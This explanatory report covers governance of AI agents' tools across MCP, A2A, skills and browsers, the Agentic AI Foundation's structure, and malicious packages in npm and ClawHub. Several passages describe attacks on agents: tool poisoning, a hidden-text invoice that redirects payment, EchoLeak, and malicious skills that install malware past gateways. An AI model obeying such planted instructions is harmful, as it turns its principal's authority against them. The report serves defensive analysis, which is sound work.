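# Governing the tools of AI agents across vendors and protocols

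## The tools an AI agent uses and what one protocol covers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through tools. A tool is anything outside the underlying language model that the agent can call to read information or to act. Search functions, accounting systems, mailboxes, web browsers and other agents can all be tools. A language model with no tools can draft a payment instruction, but it needs the right tool to make the payment.

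Few agents get all their tools from one company. A business might rent a model from one supplier, run it inside a second supplier's application, connect that to mail and accounting services from two more, and add free packages that strangers have published online. The business is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use and configures what it may access. Each company that builds or hosts a tool is a tool provider, and the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts is its principal. After a mistaken payment, it may take four different companies to establish who permitted it, who could have refused it, what record remains and who is responsible for the loss.

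Discussion of how to govern agents' tools has tended to focus on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Its maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software development kits when they released the current version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But MCP covers only some of the routes by which an agent reaches a tool, and rules written for MCP do not affect the others.

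### How a tool call works

Tool use follows much the same sequence across vendors, and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes it clearly. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the tool's inputs. If the task needs a tool, the model replies with a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. This request has no effect on the outside world until the application reads it and runs the operation. The application then sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far, and the model either requests another call or writes its final answer.

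Anthropic says the model "never runs anything on its own". It proposes a call, and the natural time to refuse is before the call runs, when the deployer's application can check it, ask a person to decide, or drop it. But Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a couple of other tools on its own servers, and the deployer normally finds out about those calls only after they have run. For these tools, the deployer's main decision is whether to switch them on at all.

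The model works from a tool's description and the results the tool returns, and never sees its code. A dishonest provider can put anything in either the description or the results. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the US think tank New America, describes "tool poisoning" attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in a tool's description, where the model reads them but the user does not.

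### Channels, and MCP's share of them

A channel is the route by which an agent reaches a tool. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) channel, the AI application is the "host" and each outside program that offers tools is a "server", which may run on the user's machine or on a company's computers elsewhere. According to the MCP project's overview, the host requests a list of tools from every connected server, merges the lists into one registry for the model, and routes each call to the server that offers the tool. Because the connection is standard, developers don't need to build a custom adapter for every pairing of model and tool.

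Other channels work differently, and several of them predate MCP.

| Channel | What it is | Does MCP cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in functions and direct interfaces | Code that a developer writes into the agent, or a direct call to a service's programming interface (API) | No |
| MCP servers | Programs that offer tools through the standard | Yes |
| Skills | Packages of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task | In part: an optional extension covers how an agent finds and loads them |
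| Plugins and extensions | Modules that add abilities to an application, such as a browser extension that fills in forms | No |
| Connected accounts | A mailbox or shared drive that a user has linked to the agent | Only where an MCP server makes the connection |
| Browser and shell | Control of web pages, or of the computer's command line | Only where an MCP server supplies the controls, and then not what lies behind them |
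| Other agents | Agents, often at another firm, that accept tasks | No: a separate standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), does this |

The skills row is recent, as the Model Context Protocol working group on skills completed its extension in September 2026. The group's charter excludes two things that matter for control. The group cannot require applications to behave in any particular way, and it leaves to others the installable packages that combine skills, servers and settings.

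An agent can also reach the same account through several channels. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach the Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser if the user supplies the login, or through a tool that runs code if the user supplies a credential for Google's interface. An administrator who blocks only the dedicated tool leaves the other two channels open.

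Even for the calls it carries, MCP standardises messages more than it controls conduct. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny a call and that the user be asked to confirm sensitive operations. Keeping a log for audit is also only a recommendation in the Model Context Protocol project's latest draft. The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), had already left the host application to enforce consent, so how much consent a user really exercises depends on who built the application. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) regard MCP as a necessary layer for interoperability but not a complete solution for governance, although most of them work at Microsoft, which builds on MCP. They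 point out that a tool's description tells an agent how to call it but cannot guarantee that the call is authorised or safe in context.

### Settling an invoice

Suppose the office manager of a small firm tells an AI assistant to settle the outstanding invoice from the firm's printing supplier.

The assistant starts in the manager's mailbox, which it can open because she connected the account some weeks earlier. To do that, she typed her password on the mail provider's own page. This step is authentication, which establishes who someone is. The page then listed the permissions the assistant requested, such as reading messages, and she approved them. This step is authorization, which settles what a person, or software acting for that person, may do. Most large services run this exchange through OAuth, an open standard that lets one company's software use an account at another company without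 learning the password. The mail provider then issued the assistant an access token, a digital credential that lets software use an account or service within stated limits. The assistant attaches the token to each request. Tokens usually expire, but many services also issue a second credential that renews them without asking the user again, so one approval may last for months. By approving the access, the manager made a delegation, a grant of part of her authority to an agent, and nobody asks her to approve it again today.

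Once it has the invoice, the assistant loads a skill that sets out how the firm pays its suppliers. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that an agent has the name and description of every installed skill from the start, so it can tell when one applies. Whoever installed the skill, perhaps a colleague in finance who found it in a public catalogue, gave the assistant permission to use it. Any script in the skill runs on the firm's computer with whatever rights the assistant has there. Relying on the skill to keep the assistant within the firm's payment rules would be unwise, because in early experiments that the Agentic AI Foundation reported, models often ignored the available skills and used the tools directly.

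The skill directs the assistant to the firm's accounting service, which has an MCP server. The assistant presents a second token that only permits lookups, and the server lists tools for finding purchase orders. The current MCP rules allow a server to offer different tools depending on the authorization sent with the request, so when the manager approves a token with broader permissions, the list also includes a payment tool. The server can also halt a call midway and request more input, such as confirmation from the user. This is the only step in the task where the standard gives the tool provider a ready-made way to stop and ask the manager.

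The invoice is higher than the purchase order. To find out why, the assistant opens the supplier's web portal in a browser that is already signed in as the manager. She gave the assistant permission by leaving herself signed in. The supplier gave her permission when it opened her account, but it has not approved any agent and may not be able to tell that one is using the portal. A browser session doesn't come with a list of allowed operations, so the assistant can click anything she could.

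The portal refers billing questions to the supplier's own agent, and the two agents communicate over A2A, the open standard by which agents find one another and hand over tasks. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. An agent on A2A publishes what it can do but need not reveal its plans, tools or instructions. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement appeals to companies because it keeps their internal workings private, but they warn that it also makes debugging, verification and the assignment of liability harder. The supplier's agent replies that paper prices have risen, and the assistant pays. The supplier's agent may have consulted three other systems to get that answer, using permissions that the supplier gave and the manager's firm will never see.

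An agent's toolset is the set of tools it can reach at a given moment, whoever supplies them. In this task, the toolset began as a mailbox and grew to include a script, some accounting look-ups, a payment function, every site the manager was signed in to, and, indirectly, whatever the supplier's agent could do. This happened without anyone updating the assistant's software. If a security team had listed the assistant's tools that morning, the list would have missed most of them.

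### How valid permissions can add up to a theft

The email could instead come from a fraudster, and the attached invoice could contain a line of white text on a white page saying that the supplier has a new bank account and that payment should go there. Text planted in what an agent reads that the agent mistakes for instructions is called prompt injection. A language model receives the manager's request, document contents and tool results as one stream of text, and developers have no fully reliable way to make it distinguish instructions from other content. New America cites a case known as EchoLeak, in which a prompt hidden in an email caused an agent to leak private information from earlier conversations.

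The assistant has a right to handle the firm's money that the fraudster lacks. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Better authentication does not prevent this, because the token is genuine, the manager did issue it, and the accounting service correctly recognises both.

Least privilege does help. Under this rule, an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For the invoice, that might mean permission to read mail but not send it, and a payment token that expires within the hour, is capped at the purchase order amount, and works only for bank accounts the finance department has already approved. The hidden text may still mislead the model, but the accounting service refuses the transfer because the fraudster's account is not on the list.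 Such limits have to hold along the whole chain of delegation. If the assistant passes part of the task to another agent along with its full token, the limits on the first agent no longer give any protection.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A payroll program needs the same access every month, so an engineer can specify it in advance. Nobody knew at the start of the invoice task that it would involve a web portal or another firm's agent. A manager who tires of approving requests one by one will be tempted to approve everything in advance. The browser is the worst case because a signed-in session generally carries all of the user's rights on that site.

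All of this concerns permission, which settles beforehand what may be done. Accountability determines who must explain what happened afterwards and who must make good any loss. It can easily be unclear who is accountable even when everyone had permission. Suppose the limits were missing and the money went to the fraudster. The firm has lost money and has no obvious party to turn to. The mail provider can show the manager's consent, the accounting service can show a valid token, and the assistant's vendor can point to terms under which customers supervise their own agents. The colleague in finance installed a skill that worked as described.

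Sorting it out would take an audit trail, a record showing who did what, through which tool and on whose authority. At least some of the pieces exist in the logs of the mail provider, the assistant's vendor, the accounting service and the supplier. Different companies control these logs and keep them in different formats, and the logs share no reference for the task unless somebody arranged one beforehand. New America notes a related problem with consent, since a single prompt can now set off actions across dozens of services that the user neither authorised nor saw.

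### What 177,000 tools can show

It is unclear how much of agents' real work goes through MCP rather than other channels. The best large-scale evidence on MCP comes from Stein's study at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein collected public MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a server registry, covering November 2024, when the protocol appeared, to February 2026. The initial search found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

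A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. To estimate use, Stein took download figures from the main public package libraries for JavaScript and Python, where he could match 3,854 of the servers.

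Half of the published tools only read data. Action tools made up 36% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% at the start of the period to about 65%. The growth came mostly from general-purpose tools, which operate a browser or a whole computer. These were 14% of tools and 45% of downloads, and nearly all downloads of general-purpose servers were of servers that could act. Stein concludes that the potentially consequential actions are happening in the least controlled settings, the open web and users' desktops, which are harder to police than a narrow connection to a single service. Software development accounted for two thirds of the tools and 90% of server downloads, so payments are still a small share, but the number of servers able to execute them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

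Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Fourteen human experts each checked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 81% of them on the split between perception, reasoning and action. On whether a tool was general-purpose, six experts agreed 72% of the time, which is only fair agreement after allowing for chance. For the download shares, Stein makes the strong assumption that one installation of a server equals one use of every tool on it. An installation of a server with twenty tools therefore counts twenty times as much as an installation of a server with one, even if users only ever use one of the twenty.

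The larger difficulty, which Stein acknowledges, is that a download records that somebody installed a package but not whether they called its tools. Download counts will over-represent developers who are trying things out. They also leave out private tools that companies build for themselves. Remote servers may need no download, and neither do the ready-made connectors inside products such as Claude's own app, which is how many office workers would encounter MCP. Stein also captured each server's tools at only one point in time, so the study cannot show how often providers change what a server offers after people rely on it.

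If the office manager's firm had been in the data, the study could have recorded the accounting server, provided the firm had installed it from a public library. It could also have recorded the browser if that came as an MCP server, but a count of tools would show only that a browser was available, not whether the agent used it to read delivery notes or empty an account. The study would have missed the skill, the supplier's agent and any direct connection to the mailbox. Stein calls his results a lower bound on what agents can do, expects tool counts to become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, and suggests tracking published skills as a partial remedy.

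### The case for governing the whole toolset

Geordie AI, a security company, argues that deployers should stop treating MCP as the limit of what they need to govern. The argument is worth considering, but with some caution, because Geordie sells this wider kind of governance and ends its guide with an invitation to book a demonstration. The summary of Geordie's *Beyond the MCP* promises "three foundational principles" without listing them, but they appear in its *Skills, Plugins, and Shell Commands* (2026). The two download pages have the same subtitle, so the papers seem to be one guide under different names.

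The guide contrasts agents with conventional software, where developers declare a program's connections in advance and a security team can read the list and trust it until the next release. An agent's toolset often comes together while it works. Geordie gives the example of a procurement agent that has the same instructions in two business units but can raise purchase orders in one and only look up suppliers in the other. An agent can even write itself a skill, gaining an ability that nobody granted. Approval given at the outset therefore becomes outdated, sometimes within minutes.

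The second strand concerns gateways, software between agents and tools that can inspect, allow, refuse and record calls. Geordie accepts that gateways are useful for the traffic that passes through them, but objects that shell commands, browser extensions and many skills do not, so a security team relying on gateways sees only part of what agents do. Skills pose a further problem, because a person who approves one visible action may be approving a chain of retrievals, calls and decisions inside it. The guide also counts documents, tickets and web pages as part of the toolset because what an agent reads can change what it does next, as the fraudster's invoice illustrates.

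Geordie derives its principles from this. Inventory means listing every capability around an agent, including those the security team does not yet know about. Continuity means continuously monitoring the links between agents and tools, whereas many firms would check them only at approval. Context means basing control on what the agent can actually call, read and load in its working environment as a task develops.

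The guide's diagnosis holds up well and does not depend on Geordie's word. Stein's Google Drive example illustrates the same point about multiple routes, and Xiong and colleagues reach a compatible view of MCP's limits. The proposed remedy is thin. The guide offers no measurements and does not explain how a firm would discover a capability it does not know exists, and its third principle is closer to an aspiration than a procedure.

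It also does not consider the alternative of shrinking the toolset until a firm can govern it. A deployer could switch off the browser and the shell, route everything through a few narrow MCP tools, and accept that the assistant will sometimes have to leave the supplier's portal to a person. Stein notes that narrow tools are easier to govern, since a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, unlike a browser. But this restriction would make the assistant less useful, and Stein's download figures show a trend toward general-purpose tools, which rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period, though narrow tools still made up half.

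## The Agentic AI Foundation: who sets the rules for shared protocols

One organisation now hosts the main standards for agents that reach their tools through a shared protocol. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and controlled it until 9 December 2025, when it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The AAIF is a new body within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, a framework for running agents, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for telling coding agents how a project works. In the launch announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Anthropic's chief product officer said the donation would keep MCP "open, neutral, and community-driven as it becomes critical infrastructure for AI".

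The foundation had ten projects by October 2026. In June it took in agentgateway, a gateway that handles MCP and A2A traffic alongside ordinary web requests. Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* lists access logs and access rules for individual tools among the gateway's features. A2A joined in August from another part of the Linux Foundation, to which Google had donated it in 2025 after launching it that April. A second gateway, Agent Router, joined in September. It grew out of work at Bloomberg, whose engineers had found that every model supplier used a different interface. It gives developers one address for models and MCP tools, while a central team holds the credentials and sets quotas. Four more projects joined on 22 October, including Agent Skills, which Anthropic contributed (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

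The same foundation therefore looks after standards for three of the channels by which agents reach tools: MCP servers, other agents and skills. None of its ten projects is a standard for browser sessions or connected accounts. The two gateways can refuse and record calls, but they are optional, and the foundation's adoption of them does not protect a deployer who never installs one.

### Eight companies and two maintainers

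The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sorts its members into tiers by what they pay. The top tier, platinum, has had the same eight members since the launch: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter forbids a ninth. The foundation still lists the tier at a price of $350,000, marked "Not Available".

Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. Gold members, who pay at least $200,000, share one seat among dozens of companies, including IBM, Huawei and JPMorgan Chase. Silver and associate members have no seat. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 members in October, and the eight platinum members fill eight of the nine seats on the board. Platinum members also appoint everyone on a separate technical committee, which oversees good practice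 and the foundation's technical vision. If the office manager's firm had fewer than a hundred employees, it could join for $10,000, according to the foundation's price list, but it would have no representative on either body.

In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) compare the charters of AAIF and two similar Linux Foundation bodies, and point to a clause in AAIF's that they did not find in the other two. During a three-year "startup period", any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new rules or policies, a higher cap on platinum members and the admission of further projects. By their reading, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each have this veto. Anthropic could have used it to keep A2A out, and evidently chose not to.

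The veto concerns the foundation's own affairs. MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol, and even fewer people control those decisions. Two lead maintainers have "ultimate authority" over MCP and hold the position for life. Under them, six core maintainers make the final technical decisions, followed by maintainers, members and contributors. Anyone can become a contributor. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to how MCP is governed, and no one else can remove them.

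This model is common in open source, where developers call it the "benevolent dictator for life". Other Linux Foundation projects put limits on it. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a lead maintainer on the same model, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove him. Contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. Arrangements also differ within AAIF. Agentic AI Foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026) reports that five companies share Agent Router's nine maintainer seats and none has a majority. AAIF evidently doesn't require projects to distribute power when they join, and MCP's hierarchy didn't change when it was donated.

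The foundation and MCP also share leaders. A lead maintainer of MCP chairs the technical committee, and a core maintainer co-chairs it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists OpenAI's Nick Cooper as both a board member and an MCP core maintainer. Everyone in MCP's leadership works for one of the eight platinum companies.

The foundation defends its neutrality by arguing that competitors will build together only on something none of them controls. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) makes this case for A2A, whose backers include direct rivals. No company can win a board vote alone, since each has at most one of the nine seats. But any one of three companies can block a change to the foundation's rules, which is a lot of power within a neutral body. Bucknall and colleagues don't allege that anyone has abused it, but they worry that MCP's leaders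 could favour their employers' products, hold back features that would help competitors, or decline security measures that their employers find inconvenient, and that people who depend on the protocol would have no formal way to object.

Those people are mostly deployers. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts Kubernetes, has a separate board for "end users", meaning organisations that run its software without selling it. AAIF has no such board. Dissatisfied developers can copy MCP's code and start a rival, but they would need support from companies that already back MCP, and a deployer who only wants safer accounting software will not start a protocol.

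### The comparison with the internet's standards body

Bucknall and colleagues compare AAIF with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's underlying protocols, including TCP/IP, which carries data between computers, and HTTP, which carries web pages. The IETF has no members, and anyone can join a working group. Groups make decisions by "rough consensus", which the chair often judges by asking people to hum. A committee of ten contributors appoints most of the senior leaders, who generally serve two years. The IETF picks the committee at random each year from contributors who meet a test such as having attended three of the last five meetings. If twenty eligible participants sign a petition, another randomly chosen committee can dismiss a leader by a three-quarters majority.

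The IETF is less open in practice than this sounds. Companies pay employees to take part full-time "as individuals", and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the draft standards of the 2010s. Critics also describe a confrontational culture that keeps non-profit organisations away. Random selection and recall don't fix these problems, but they mean that the IETF's leaders can lose their positions, whereas MCP's lead maintainers cannot.

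Standards efforts with wider representation have also gone badly. In the 1980s, official standards bodies designed a competitor to TCP/IP called Open Systems Interconnection, with backing from the European Community and large vendors such as IBM. National delegations negotiated complete specifications before anyone had built working versions, while the IETF insisted on running code. The specifications became so complicated that companies struggled to make their products work together. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were using TCP/IP for their own email. TCP/IP won, and AAIF's founders could fairly say that their approach of writing code first and negotiating later resembles the IETF's.

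They could also say that concentrated control is good for security, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that it might be. A small group can put security first and build it into the official software, where a larger body might argue for years. The history of web encryption supports this argument more than Bucknall and colleagues suggest. The IETF standardised HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default. The technology worked, but certificates cost money, installation was difficult, and sites without encryption faced few consequences. Free certificates from a project called Let's Encrypt, browser warnings about unencrypted sites, and a US government order covering federal websites finally changed this. A few powerful organisations took these steps without needing the agreement of website owners in general.

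Whether MCP's leaders would use their position in the same way is another matter. Two disputes give some evidence.

### Client registration

When the office manager connected her mailbox, the mail provider had to know which application was requesting access. Normally, a developer registers the application with the provider in advance and receives an identifier. This works poorly for MCP, because any application may connect to any server without prior arrangement. In March 2025, MCP's maintainers added OAuth, the standard behind such approvals, as an optional feature. They relied on a method called Dynamic Client Registration, in which an unfamiliar application registers itself and receives an identifier when it first connects.

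The method left delicate security work to server developers, many of whom lacked the expertise for it. In a study cited by Bucknall and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues tested remote MCP servers that used authorization and found a flaw connected with this method in 96.6% of them. Some of the flaws allowed an attacker to intercept the temporary code that an application exchanges for an access token. The attacker could then obtain a genuine token, based on the user's real approval, and the service would have little reason to refuse it.

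That percentage is alarming, but it is the share of servers with a weakness, not the share that were broken into. It also excludes servers with no authorization at all, which had nothing to test and may be less secure.

In November 2025, shortly before the donation, the maintainers moved to another method, Client ID Metadata Documents. The application publishes a description of itself at a web address, which also serves as its identifier. A server can look the application up there instead of keeping a register of unfamiliar applications. The second method came eight months after the first, which is fast for a standard, probably in part because a small group had final authority. But the maintainers kept the old method as a fallback, because software that depended on it would otherwise have stopped working. They had authority over the text of the standard but not over the thousands of servers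 that other people had already built, each of which stays as it is until its owner changes it.

### OX Security and the launch of local servers

The second dispute began in April 2026 and concerned servers that run on the user's own computer. To start one, an AI application checks its settings for the program to launch. OX Security, a security company, disclosed that MCP's official development kits pass this instruction to the operating system without checking it. Anyone able to influence the settings could therefore make the computer run a program they chose. Everything developers build on the kits inherits this behaviour.

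One proposed remedy was to have applications launch only verified servers, each with a published manifest, a file that specifies what the server is and how to start it. Anthropic replied that there was no vulnerability in MCP. Under the protocol's trust model, the settings are presumed trustworthy, and the host application's developer is responsible for protecting them. An update to MCP's security policy then made this position explicit. MCP had belonged to the foundation for four months by then, but by Bucknall and colleagues' account, it was Anthropic that answered.

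Anthropic's argument has some merit. This part of MCP is meant to start programs, and an attacker who can rewrite an application's settings often already has access to the computer. A host application can also track where its settings came from and warn the user more easily than a protocol can. But people copy settings from web pages without reading them closely, and an agent with access to files may be able to edit the settings itself. Leaving the protection to host developers also means that each of them, including the small ones, has to build it separately, whereas a change to the official kits would have reached most of them at once.

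The remedy would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server authors would have had to publish manifests in the right form, and application developers would have had to enforce them, at roughly the same time. More people must act together as more servers appear, so a fix that looks too difficult this year is likely to look harder next year. Bucknall and colleagues see this pattern in the internet's history, although they say they have not measured a security deficit in MCP.

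As a result, the vendor of the AI assistant used by the office manager's firm is responsible for checking what the assistant launches, and the firm would have to ask that vendor whether it does. MCP's current specification likewise still leaves consent to application developers, and the official registry puts off scanning servers' code to a later version.

The two episodes only weakly support the idea that concentrated control speeds up security improvements. In the first, MCP's leaders acted quickly but could not retire the old method. In the second, they had the authority to impose a fix but considered the problem someone else's responsibility. A more open body might have made the same decision, given the drawbacks of a fix, but people who disagreed would at least have had a procedure for reopening it.

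Some measures could change the ecosystem without breaking it. Bucknall and colleagues take three from the history of HTTPS: free tools that scan and certify servers, official software development kits that warn users by default about uncertified servers, and certification requirements from large buyers or government agencies. All three need an agreed definition of a certified server, which MCP does not yet have. They would also do little about prompt injection, because that weakness lies in the models and the protocol only carries the text.

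### What the protocols leave out

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) checks five specifications against six requirements to find what the protocols lack altogether. The specifications are MCP; A2A; the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), IBM's format for structured messages and negotiation between agents; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents without a central registry; and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

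The requirements come from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and corporate and legal standards. *Membership* means rules for admitting and removing participants and assigning them roles. *Deliberation* is structured argument, with challenges and responses, and *voting* is a way to combine preferences. *Dissent* means keeping minority views in the record of a decision. *Escalation* means having defined conditions for sending a decision to a human authority. *Audit* requires a tamper-evident log from which someone can reconstruct how the decision was made. A protocol gets two points for each requirement its specification fully meets and one for each it partly meets.

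| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Dissent | Escalation | Audit | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 1 |
| A2A | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 1 |
| ACP | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 2 |
| ANP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 |
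| ERC-8004 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 2 |

No protocol fully meets any requirement. Kang and Diponegoro conclude that governing groups of agents requires a new layer above the existing protocols. A2A could in principle carry such rules in an extension, but they found that nobody had proposed one. MCP would be poorly suited to them because it is built for an agent on one side and a tool on the other.

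These scores measure how well a protocol supports agents that make decisions together, such as the paper's example of a panel of five agents that must decide whether a system's design complies with the rules. Most tool use doesn't involve group decisions. MCP scores zero for escalation even though a server can pause a call and ask the user for input, because the requirement is for a mechanism that refers a group's decision to someone in authority. None of the six requirements covers whether a tool provider can refuse a call or whether an agent's access is narrower than its principal's, so a protocol could score twelve and still let the assistant pay the fraudster's invoice.

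Parts of the table are also out of date. IBM's protocol, in the third row, merged into A2A, in the second row, in August 2025. MCP's score is for its November 2025 version, and its single point, for audit, rests partly on sessions, which linked a series of exchanges between an application and a server. The current version, from July 2026, is stateless, meaning that the server treats each request as complete in itself. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that direct discovery has replaced the opening exchange that used to establish a session. This makes large services easier to run, but anyone who wants to reconstruct a whole task from the server's records has to link the requests some other way.

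Audit is the most important column for an agent's tools, and the finding is well supported there. MCP has no tamper-evident log. A2A has an optional extension, Traceability, that attaches a common reference to related messages. The scattered logs in the invoice example lacked such a reference. However, the extension does not protect the records against alteration.

The two protocols also handle permissions differently, which the matrix doesn't show. An MCP server lists specific operations, so a firm can allow or refuse each one. An A2A agent accepts a whole task and decides how to carry it out, so the firm that delegates the task can choose the agent but can't approve the individual steps. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, A2A has let agents sign their "agent cards", the descriptions they publish of themselves, so that the receiving side can check cryptographically whose agent it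 is dealing with. The signature doesn't show what the agent's principal has permitted it to do, a problem that the US standards agency NIST is examining outside both protocols.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) offers terms that fit this better than the matrix does, dividing an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. It argues that ordinary access control governs only data access, and that the other three need control at the moment of action. MCP's authorization covers data access and, through the tools it reveals, some tool use. The accounting service's server design determines whether a payment token is limited to the amount on the purchase order. With A2A, the supplier's agent decides which tools to use, within the supplier's limits. If that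 agent looks up the order over MCP before it replies, the manager's firm can match its own log to the supplier's only if both companies have chosen to pass along a common reference.

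## The Postmark package and the ClawHub skills: malicious tools in public catalogues

A shared standard specifies how an agent calls a tool, but not whether the tool is malicious. Developers often get tools from public catalogues where almost anyone can publish. One is npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, which carries many MCP servers. Another is ClawHub, the catalogue of skills for OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot (The Hacker News, 2026). People installed malicious tools from npm in September 2025 and from ClawHub in early 2026. The attackers didn't need to steal a password to gain access.

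### One added line in an email server

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. Its official MCP server, whose code is on GitHub, lets an agent send mail through a customer's account. A developer with no connection to the company copied that code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. A public record of malicious packages, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms the version number.

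Users had given the package permission to send their mail. When an agent asked the server to send a message, the server sent it and reported success, but the agent never saw the added blind-copy recipient. A gateway inspecting MCP traffic would have missed it because the server added the recipient after the call arrived. Postmark could in principle have refused the copies, but the requests carried a real customer's credential, and blind copies are an ordinary feature of email. Postmark told customers to search their email logs, which contained the evidence.

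Koi admits that its estimate of the damage is a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in use, and estimated that 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were affected. The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total.

The Hacker News reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The 15 good versions therefore came out in about two days, and the version number made the package look more established than it was. Koi also warns that a tool can earn trust for months before it turns bad, which is possible but does not match these dates. The OSV record appeared on 26 September, 11 days after the upload, so a firm that refused any package less than a month old would have avoided this one.

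The developer didn't answer Koi's questions. He deleted the package from npm, but copies that people had already installed kept sending out mail. Postmark said it was not involved and had never published its server on npm, which had left the name free for someone else to take. Users had to remove the package and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Koi also made the best-known count of malicious skills on ClawHub. With help from an OpenClaw agent, its researcher Oren Yomtov examined all 2,857 skills in the catalogue and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. By 16 February 2026, the catalogue had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, or about 8%. One campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, appeared to account for 335 of the original 341.

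The ClawHavoc skills were disguised as useful tools, including 57 for YouTube and 17 for Google Workspace, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's. Their professional-looking instructions listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program was malware. On Macs it stole saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and on Windows it could record keystrokes. The six other skills worked differently. Two, for example, did the market searches they advertised but also gave an attacker control of the computer.

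Other counts vary widely. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by another security company, Snyk, of 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 2%. The companies looked at different times and may have counted different things. A few prolific publishers can also change these percentages a lot. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub repositories.

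Skills bypass an MCP gateway more completely than the Postmark package did. To use a function on an MCP server, an agent has to send a request, which the gateway can at least inspect. With a skill, the agent reads the text and follows it using the tools it already has. If the instructions include installing a program, the agent can do so from the command line without sending an MCP message, and some ClawHavoc skills included instructions for the user to install it by hand. If the colleague in finance from the invoice example had picked one of these skills, the accounting server's log would have looked normal while the malware collected the firm's passwords.

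### What the catalogues check now

Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, to scan every skill when it is published and every day after that. An AI model also reviews the whole package. ClawHub approves skills that appear benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw conceded that this was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction written in ordinary language doesn't match any virus signature.

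Unit 42 examined the catalogue between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, yet ClawHub's audit gave it a "Pass". Another included a file so large that many scanners would skip it. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells Koi's product, so the two are not independent and both gain from alarm about skills. However, OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

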